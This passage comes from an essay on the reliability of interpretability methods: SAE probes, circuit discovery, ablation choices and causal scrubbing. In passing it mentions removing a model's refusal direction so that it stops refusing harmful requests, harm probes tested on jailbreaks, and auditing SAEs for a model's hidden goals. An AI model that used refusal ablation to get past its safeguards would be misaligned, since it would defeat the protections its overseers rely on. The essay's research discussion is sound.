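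The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. But the test texts were the same kind as the training texts, and no public benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts in natural language. The near-perfect linear probe for harmful intent also worked on new jailbreaks, which suggests that the problem doesn't affect every shift.

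### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe on them. SAEs need no labels, so they may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

Smith and colleagues found a real counterpart to the invented dataset in which every dangerous request was a question. One of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and it turned out that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE, which it outperformed.

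Kantamneni and colleagues likewise noticed that a latent active on punctuation could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, and found that the ChatGPT texts in their dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. They later got the same clue from an ordinary probe by looking at the tokens it scored highest in a large corpus. SAEs are still convenient for this because people have already published descriptions of many latents.

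A latent used in this way only has to lead the researcher to something they can check directly, such as how many texts end in a full stop. It can do this even if it doesn't transfer to new data or recur when the autoencoder is trained with another seed.

Some latents do transfer. Heindrich and colleagues found a few that matched the linear probe on a second set of questions about passages, and they cite earlier work in which latents for detecting bioweapons content worked well across languages in some settings. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, removing the direction of the chat SAE's best refusal latent was slightly more effective than removing the refusal direction itself at stopping the model from refusing harmful requests.

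Failing to find a latent is much weaker evidence than finding one. An auditor who searches an SAE for signs of a hidden goal and finds none can't conclude that the model has no such goal, because an SAE trained with another seed or on another corpus might have a latent for it.

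## Do circuits found on one set of prompts hold on others?

Researchers usually find a circuit using a few hundred or a few thousand prompts built from a handful of templates, whereas an SAE is trained on millions of tokens of varied text. There is therefore even more reason to ask of a circuit than of an SAE whether it describes the network or only the data it came from.

### How researchers find a circuit

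The most studied example is the indirect-object task, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit in GPT-2 small in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They found the circuit by hand, but most researchers now use an automated procedure along these lines:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the one above. The altered prompt has the same form but three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so it has no right answer.
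2. Choose a measure of the behaviour. Here it is the logit difference, which is the score the model gives to the right name minus the score it gives to the wrong one.
3. Score every edge, meaning every connection through which one component's output reaches another, by activation patching: record how much the logit difference on the clean prompt changes when that edge carries its activation from the altered prompt.
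4. Average each edge's effect over all the prompts.
5. Keep the edges whose average effect is above a cut-off. These edges are the circuit.
6. Run the clean prompts with everything outside the circuit switched off, and calculate faithfulness as the logit difference that remains, as a percentage of the full network's.

In symbols, the effect of edge e on a clean prompt x with altered partner x′ is

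S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e's activation taken from x′) − Y(x),

where Y is the logit difference. If Y is normally 3.0 and falls to 2.4 when one edge carries the altered activation, the effect of that edge is −0.6.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and measuring each edge's effect exactly takes two runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and altered inputs. Another method, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

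### Faithfulness depends on how the rest is switched off

Researchers switch off (ablate) a component by replacing its activation with something uninformative, such as zeros, the average activation over the altered prompts, or the activation from one altered prompt. They can also replace whole components or single edges, at every token or only at some. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

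The original test of the indirect-object circuit replaced whole components with averages and gave a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the test's design, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified both edges and token positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did.

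A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 90%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 150%) gives 112.5%. The original study used the first method, which also gave the real circuit a lower score than the second did.

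The 87% is also an average over prompts with very different results. Faithfulness on individual prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, and on a few prompts it was in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can match the network well on average.

These choices can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the network carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge is not part of the circuit by that test. But it is part of the circuit when the test replaces its activation with zeros, because this destroys the position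 information and breaks the program.

Three automated methods had seemed to make mistakes on such networks, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct one. A circuit therefore depends on the ablation as well as the prompts. Replacing activations with their averages over the altered prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so it tests how the network chooses between names. Replacing activations with zeros also tests what makes the network output a name at all.

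In bigger models, a circuit's scores can differ widely between tests. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) found that one indirect-object circuit in Gemma 2 2B scored a perfect 1.00 with activation patching but 0.24 when they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros.

### Resampled prompts give different circuits

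In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked how much a circuit changes when only the prompts change. They measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used EAP's gradient estimates instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

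The averages can still be reliable despite that much variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The cut-off is a bigger problem, because an edge whose average effect is close to it will be in some circuits and not in others, even if the average differs only slightly between them.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The researchers ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They tested the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than a given one.

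They changed the prompts in three ways. They resampled the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals. They also generated fresh datasets from the same source, and they paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. The last two columns average the results for only the indirect-object and later-year tasks, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

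| Prompts | Overlap, all tasks | Overlap, two tasks | Circuit error, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuits seem much less stable under resampling than on fresh data, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, yet fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. The average over n prompts drawn with replacement varies about as much as the average over n fresh prompts, which is why statisticians use resampling as a substitute for collecting new data. The repeated prompts therefore can't explain the gap.

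The circuit errors suggest that the experiments differed in more than whether the prompts were resampled or fresh. For Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect-object task, the average error was 0.66 with resampled prompts and 0.15 with fresh ones. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error. The experiments may have used different numbers of prompts or different original datasets, and either could also have affected the overlap. The low overlap of 0.561 is still a reason for caution about circuits found in that particular way, but the comparison doesn't show that fresh prompts are safer than resampled ones.

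Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. For the later-year task on the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of the method with their median circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.086, for a variant that took the median effect of each edge instead of the sum and used a different ablation. But this variant kept 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so the overlap could have been at most 0.36. The two circuits shared three edges and had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

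Large circuits, by contrast, can overlap heavily partly by chance. Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three resampled datasets in six model families, which would meet the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest. But their circuits consisted of whole components and kept 70% of them, and two random selections of that size would already have an overlap of about 0.54. An overlap therefore means little without the sizes of the circuits and the overlap expected by chance.

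By that standard, even the unstable circuits are far from random. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for the later-year task, using many different settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven edges appeared in more than 80%. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may have a stable core and a periphery that varies.

### Different edges, same behaviour

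Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such a core and tested what it could do. In their copying task, the model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three sets of sequences in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. They then tested every circuit on held-out sequences from all five conditions.

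In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

The differences also had little effect on performance. A circuit found on one sample did almost exactly as well on test data from another sample of the same band. Edges found only in one band's circuits improved accuracy when added to the shared edges, but the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own band. Edges in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task anyway. Edges in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71%, with the lowest share in the largest model.

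Redundancy could explain all of this. Suppose a network needs 20 particular edges, and at 20 other points it has two edges that do the same job. A working circuit needs the 20 particular edges and one edge from each pair, so it has 40 edges. If two runs each select one edge from every pair at random, their circuits will share about 30 of the 50 distinct edges they contain, an overlap of 0.6, and both will work perfectly. After five runs, only about 21 edges will have appeared every time, and a circuit made of those would be broken at about 19 points. But one edge in each pair must have appeared in at least three of the five runs, so the edges that appeared in most runs make a working circuit.

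In this example, we can say that the network uses one of two edges at a given point, but it would be wrong to name one in particular. The majority circuit is no more correct than the circuit made from the other edge of each pair. More runs can show which edges are indispensable, but they can't identify the real one among equivalent edges, because no single edge is the real one. The small network described at the start has the same ambiguity, since either of two nodes could produce its output.

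The findings of Méloux and colleagues and of Bayat Makou and colleagues are therefore compatible, because the list of edges can vary across samples even when the computation is stable. In the Pythia models, induction heads, which copy earlier text, mostly belonged to the edges shared by all conditions, so the broad account of how these models copy doesn't depend on the sample.

However, redundancy explains only the differences between circuits that work. With the default settings, Méloux and colleagues' indirect-object circuits for the two Llama models had seven edges each and disagreed with the full network on about two thirds of prompts. Two such circuits may differ because both are incomplete. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to make circuits the same size as their ACDC ones, and these also performed poorly. In the larger models, they recovered at most 15% of the network's accuracy,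 compared with at least 79% for the ACDC circuits.

Transfer was also imperfect. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may fully explain the difference. The results also depend on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros, the circuits' accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance.

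A good transfer result is informative only if the same test would have detected a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of the models, a separate test confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

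They also found that a common testing shortcut would have hidden the weakness of incomplete circuits. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit. Doing this with the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it restored many edges that the method had not selected.

### Stable circuits that fail on new prompts

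Conversely, a circuit can be stable without transferring. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" for a thing. They found a circuit in each of four models using 500 pairs of prompts and tested it on the rest. Repeating the search on three different samples produced circuits with an overlap between 0.8 and 1.0.

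They then changed the prompts, the answers or both. The new prompts came from BLiMP, a public collection of English test sentences, and the new answers were names of people and things instead of common nouns. Each cell gives the full model's accuracy, then the original circuit's.

| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.85, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.05 |
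| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.84, 0.33 | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.52 |

Most circuits performed reasonably well after one change, but all four performed much worse than the full model after both. Stability across samples could not have predicted this, because every sample came from the same template. The dangerous requests had the same limitation, since all of them were questions.

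Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuit they found for this behaviour is not the only one. Their circuits also don't explain the models' mistakes, because the researchers followed standard practice and, before looking for circuits, discarded every pair in which the model didn't choose correctly for both prompts. Each model chose correctly for both in only 45% to 50% of the pairs.

New prompts can test the explanation of a circuit as well as the circuit itself. According to the published explanation, the indirect-object circuit detects the repeated name and suppresses it, leaving the other name as the answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses prompts for which this rule should fail. In one, "Mary was happy" comes between the two parts of the sentence, so both names occur twice and the rule doesn't determine which to suppress.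 In another, Mary occurs three times and John twice, so a model following the rule should suppress "Mary" and answer "John". If a model still answers "Mary", it must be doing something the rule leaves out, even if the circuit includes all the right components.

In 2024 work cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that this circuit fails systematically on some types of ordinary, harmless input.

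### Formal tests and a hidden test set

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits written into a network by hand came close to the ideal, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. Circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. But the tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, so they don't show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit that passes equally well.

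*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that find circuits and other causal structure. Researchers submit their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set, an independent check that interpretability papers usually lack. Because faithfulness depends on how many edges a circuit keeps, the benchmark measures it at a range of sizes and uses the area under the resulting curve. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which parts of the network to keep did best.

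A high score on the private test set still supports claims only about similar prompts and the ablation that the benchmark uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. This fits the evidence from Pythia, where edges that recurred in most conditions made a better circuit than edges that recurred in all of them.

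### Simplified models on familiar and new data

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what each component does, and they often simplify the component first. For example, an attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and reads mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. A researcher might plot these vectors in two or three dimensions and describe the pattern. That description is useful only if a network that used only those dimensions would behave like the original.

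In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) built such networks and compared them with the originals. They first trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket still open, which it does in its second layer.

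They simplified that layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions that best captured the key and query vectors on 1,000 training sequences. The second replaced each vector with the nearest of a few cluster centres, also fitted to training sequences. The third made the head read only from the best-matching token, which requires no fitting to data.

A simplified version of the model with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar structures, where only the types of bracket had changed. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on them would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

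The single-token version made the opposite error. It matched the original on new structures but not on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was only about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly better. Someone who thought of the head as reading from one token would therefore overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting. This can't be overfitting in the narrow sense, because the simplification was not fitted to anything.

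Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the network needs for harder cases. An eight-dimensional version made mistakes similar to the original's at familiar depths, but it also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but a method that keeps the strongest directions can still discard a weak one that matters only in unusual cases. An SAE can similarly lose information about harmful prompts even when its reconstruction looks almost perfect.

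In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified them by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

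The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which a model can often guess from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. This head seems to be an induction head, the kind that does the copying in the Pythia models. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

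## What does causal scrubbing test, and what can it miss?

A faithful circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but an explanation usually also covers what each part computes. Causal scrubbing tests both claims together. The researcher states a hypothesis about the network. An algorithm then works out which activations could be swapped without changing the behaviour if the hypothesis were true, swaps them all at once, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*.

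### What counts as a hypothesis

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. The network's computation graph, G, has a node for each computation, such as an attention head, and an edge wherever one computation's output feeds into another. The interpretation graph, I, has nodes that compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3. The mapping pairs every node of I with a different node of G, and if two nodes of I are connected, the nodes they are paired with in G must be connected too. A researcher who leaves a node of G unpaired is claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour.

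The mapping implies only that when two inputs give the same answer at a node of I, the activations they produce at the corresponding node of G are interchangeable. It doesn't specify which activations represent a "yes".

Researchers may redraw G as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset. For example, they can split an activation into its component along one direction and the remainder, then claim that only that component matters.

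### One run of the algorithm

In Redwood's example, a small network takes three numbers and predicts a yes-or-no label. Its nodes A, B and C feed into node D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether either is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

Suppose the run starts from the input (5, 6, 7), labeled "yes". The algorithm works backwards from the output, and at each node it picks a random replacement from the inputs that the hypothesis allows. The table shows one possible set of picks.

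| What the algorithm replaces | What the replacement must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input for D | "Yes" to "is either of the first two above 3?" | (2, 9, 1) |
| First number for A | Not above 3, like the 2 in D's input | (1, 0, 8) |
| Second number for B | Above 3, like the 9 in D's input | (7, 5, 2) |
| Other numbers for A | Nothing | (6, 3, 5) |
| Other numbers for B | Nothing | (0, 8, 4) |
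| Whole input for C | Nothing | (9, 1, 1) |

A therefore runs on (1, 3, 5), B on (0, 5, 4) and C on (9, 1, 1). The network computes D from these activations, and the algorithm compares the final prediction with the original label, "yes". If the hypothesis is right, the prediction should still be "yes", because B received a number above 3. If A uses the third number, or D uses C, the prediction will often be wrong. The average loss over many such runs is the scrubbed loss.

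A and B have to match the input chosen for D, not the original input. Both numbers are above 3 in the original, but only the second is in D's replacement, so the swap tests the claim that D registers only whether at least one number is above 3.

Each path through the interpretation gets its own copy of the input, so testing a detailed hypothesis mixes many inputs in a single run. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

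### Resampling, zeros and averages

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from a randomly chosen input. Redwood's researchers prefer it to using zeros or averages because saying that a part of the network "doesn't matter" usually means that it carries no information about the current input that the task needs. The network may still rely on that part's activations staying within their usual range. An activation from another input is within that range but has no connection to the current input. Zeros and averages may be values that the network never produces.

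The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives an example with three modules. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but training with dropout has made it use module 3 when module 2 is switched off. If a researcher sets module 2 to zero, module 3 replaces it and module 2 looks useless. If the researcher resamples its activation instead, the network uses a plausible but wrong value and performs worse.

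*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends replacing activations with their averages. It argues that the resulting unrealistic activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then they should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is reasonable, though the dropout example shows how they could help. The paper also acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards, and that even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test with averages.

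The choice made a large difference to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had a faithfulness of 87% in the original test with averages. Variengien, who helped to find that circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. When he let every MLP block pass on information, the scrubbed network kept 50% of the original logit difference. When he also restricted the paths through the MLP blocks, it kept 22%. The results varied a lot between prompts, but with 100 samples the standard errors are only about six percentage points.

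Resampling accounts for only part of the drop. The original test let each head in the circuit receive the correct output of every other head in it, while causal scrubbing preserves only the paths that the hypothesis names. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the original claims.

### What the scores mean

Redwood's researchers summarise a test as the percentage of loss recovered:

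loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%.

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is the scrubbed loss, and L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are matched with labels from random inputs. A hypothesis that preserves the network's loss scores 100%, and one in which the output is unrelated to the input scores 0%. Scores can fall outside that range.

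They first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. On the randomly generated sequences used for the test, its accuracy was 99.99%. They tested three claims:

1. Three attention heads provide the important information. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.
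2. The two counting heads get their information from the first position, where an earlier head has recorded the share of brackets that are opening ones.
3. The third head combines separate checks made at every position.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so small errors add up. A single run testing the full hypothesis uses up to 51 different inputs. Claims 1 and 2 alone score 12 points below 100%, and adding claim 2 to claims 1 and 3 lowers the score by about the same amount.

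The full hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 1.22 and scored 72%, but a model that ignored the brackets would score higher. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. The shuffled loss was 4.30 and the network's own loss was almost zero, so this model would score 87%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scrubbed network still makes confident predictions and each mistake adds a lot to its loss, while the constant guess is never confident. But it shows that a score of 0% corresponds to a very bad model.

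The second test was about how induction heads copy tokens in a two-layer language model. Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again. On the simple account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to a position marked with A, where the token is B, and copies B.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text ending in tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Scrubbing based on the claim about what the head copies recovered 90% of the loss, compared with 79% for the claim about how it recognises the right position and 51% for the claim about what it looks for. Scrubbing based on all three claims together recovered 35%.

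These percentages use a different zero point: the loss when the induction heads receive an unrelated text. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model, so the simple account's loss was about 0.194. With a zero point of 1.0, the same account would have scored 96%. The induction and bracket scores therefore can't be compared.

### Revising a hypothesis while watching its score

The researchers then revised the induction hypothesis step by step. Allowing for the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting the induction heads match up to three consecutive tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving four first-layer heads intact raised it to 91% but made the hypothesis vaguer, so they replaced the vague part with a more specific claim that three of those heads act as if they read only the current token. This version scored 86%.

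A hypothesis revised in this way can overfit its score, just as a probe can overfit a validation set. The data came from a validation set, so the language model hadn't trained on it, but the researchers used the scores to guide their revisions. The write-up mentions no separate data for the final figure. The researchers also paired each text with the same replacement text in every experiment, which makes the scores easier to compare but means the final hypothesis wasn't tested on new pairings.

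Overfitting probably doesn't explain the main result. The early revisions raised the score by 14 to 27 points each, which is a lot to gain by luck in so few attempts, and the researchers accepted a five-point drop to make the hypothesis more specific. A later refinement is more suspect. After looking at where one attention head behaved unusually, the researchers added special treatment for quotation marks, full stops and the words "a", "an" and "to", which raised the score from 86% to 89%.

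The bracket study has a similar weakness, because the researchers scored every version of their explanation on 2,000 runs drawn from the same 100,000 sequences. They found one revision by looking for patterns in the inputs that gave the scrubbed network a high loss, and it improved the loss by only about two standard errors. A useless revision would do that well about once in 44 tries, so the more revisions they tried, the more likely it was that a useless one would look this good.

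The remedy, which takes little work, is to finalize the hypothesis and then score it once on new inputs with new swaps. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies a similar check to the simpler case of switching off one attention head, comparing the chosen head with matched controls on data not used to choose it.

### Wrong hypotheses that score well

Fresh data of the same kind can't expose every false hypothesis. In the earlier dataset where every dangerous request was a question, the hypotheses "this node represents danger" and "this node represents a question" allow the same swaps, so they get the same score. Partly correlated features cause a milder version of the problem. The researchers' first account of the bracket network left out the check for an opening bracket at the start, and it scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the 88% score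 gave no sign that a check was missing.

The algorithm can also only swap between inputs in the dataset. Suppose a hypothesis says that a node depends on a particular name appearing at three particular positions. If only one text in the dataset fits, the algorithm can only replace that text with itself, which tests nothing. Continuous quantities cause the same problem because few inputs share exactly the same value. Redwood's researchers worked on a version that would allow approximate matches, but it raised conceptual problems they hadn't solved.

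A lookup table can get a perfect score. Suppose the interpretation has one node, which lists the network's output for every input in the dataset. Causal scrubbing then permits swaps only between inputs with the same output, so the outputs don't change and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the table doesn't explain how the network works, and it has no entry for a new input.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) gives a less artificial case. A program checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks always agree on the digits 1 to 9, so the hypothesis passes perfectly, but they disagree if x is 2 and y is −1. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish two procedures with the same results if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps.

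Some false hypotheses pass because the swaps remove harmful effects along with helpful ones, and the two losses cancel. The indirect-object circuit, for example, includes heads that lower the score of the right name, perhaps to offset a rule that gives wrong answers on other text. Suppose the heads named in a hypothesis add 3 to the logit difference, and the hypothesis omits a helper that adds 1 and an inhibitor that subtracts 1, so the network's logit difference is 3. Scrubbing gives the helper and the inhibitor activations from other prompts, so on average neither favours either name. The logit difference is still 3, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score despite omitting two components.

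The bracket study had a real example of this. The researchers made an early version of claim 3 more specific by sampling the parts of the third head's input from different sequences. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the parts diluted a signal that had made the network call too many sequences unbalanced. The researchers decided the improvement was not legitimate.

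A false hypothesis can even supply answers that the network doesn't have. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, a model is asked for a bit it can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and gets 0. If the two kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points.

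Under the hypothesis, the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. To test this, the algorithm replaces each hard round with another round that has the same supposed answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happens to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round, which earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, ten times the real model's average, because the algorithm used the hypothesis to pick the right answers.

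Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In another example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the inputs are the four pairs of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ. The network always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing changes the first bit at random, which makes some answers right and others wrong, so the average loss stays at 0.5 and the false hypothesis scores 100%. This can happen only if the network makes mistakes that the swaps can correct, so it is less of a concern for the bracket network, which makes almost no mistakes.

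The paper recommends looking at the loss on individual examples. Another suggestion is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original network's. This would catch the false hypothesis about the bits, but not one that omits two components whose effects always cancel. Redwood's researchers also object that the comparison would require an explanation to account for random noise in the outputs.

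The method still works well in simpler cases. The same paper used a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Hypotheses equivalent to the true one had almost no loss, and the loss grew as more of the order was wrong.

### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood's researchers propose to catch false hypotheses with an adversary who makes a hypothesis more specific about what the network does. The adversary can forbid some of the swaps the original hypothesis allowed. If that changes the score substantially, the hypothesis has left out something important. In the inhibitor example, the adversary would require the inhibitor's activation to come from the original prompt. The logit difference would then fall from 3 to 2, exposing the omission.

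This also works for the two bits. The network is right when the second bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1. If an adversary forbids swaps only when the second bit is 1, all the errors there remain and the other swaps create new ones, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.75.

However, the proposal has a serious gap. The adversary may redraw the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and the researchers didn't know how to combine the two. In the bracket study, they only worked out by hand that an adversary would demand sampling the parts of the head's input together, which returns the score to 77%. They later described experiments that used gradient descent to search for explanations that could withstand an adversary, but reported no results. Nobody has yet demonstrated that the idea reliably rejects false explanations.

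### What became of the method

In a comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. Redwood's scores were much lower, and he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for alignment work or too incomplete to be useful.

In his later review, he was more pessimistic about interpretability than about the method. He still considered the measure the most reasonable one available by a wide margin, and saw its negative results as its main contribution. Those results helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network, and that researchers should therefore judge their methods by performance on practical tasks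 instead.

Shlegeris thought that few people had built on causal scrubbing because it was tedious to implement, made explanations look bad, and measured something that most interpretability researchers weren't focused on. Chan agreed that low scores had discouraged adoption but pointed to several successful uses on very small models. In Chan's own test, a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up well. This shows that an explanation can pass the test, though it doesn't contradict Shlegeris's claim about larger networks.

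More work has drawn on causal scrubbing than has applied it in full. It inspired ACDC, an automated circuit-finding method, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to averages. Barez and colleagues list two popular ways to check a causal explanation, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. Interchange interventions compare the network's output with a proposed algorithm's prediction, while causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to decide which swaps to allow.

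## Can a search over alignments make a false hypothesis pass?

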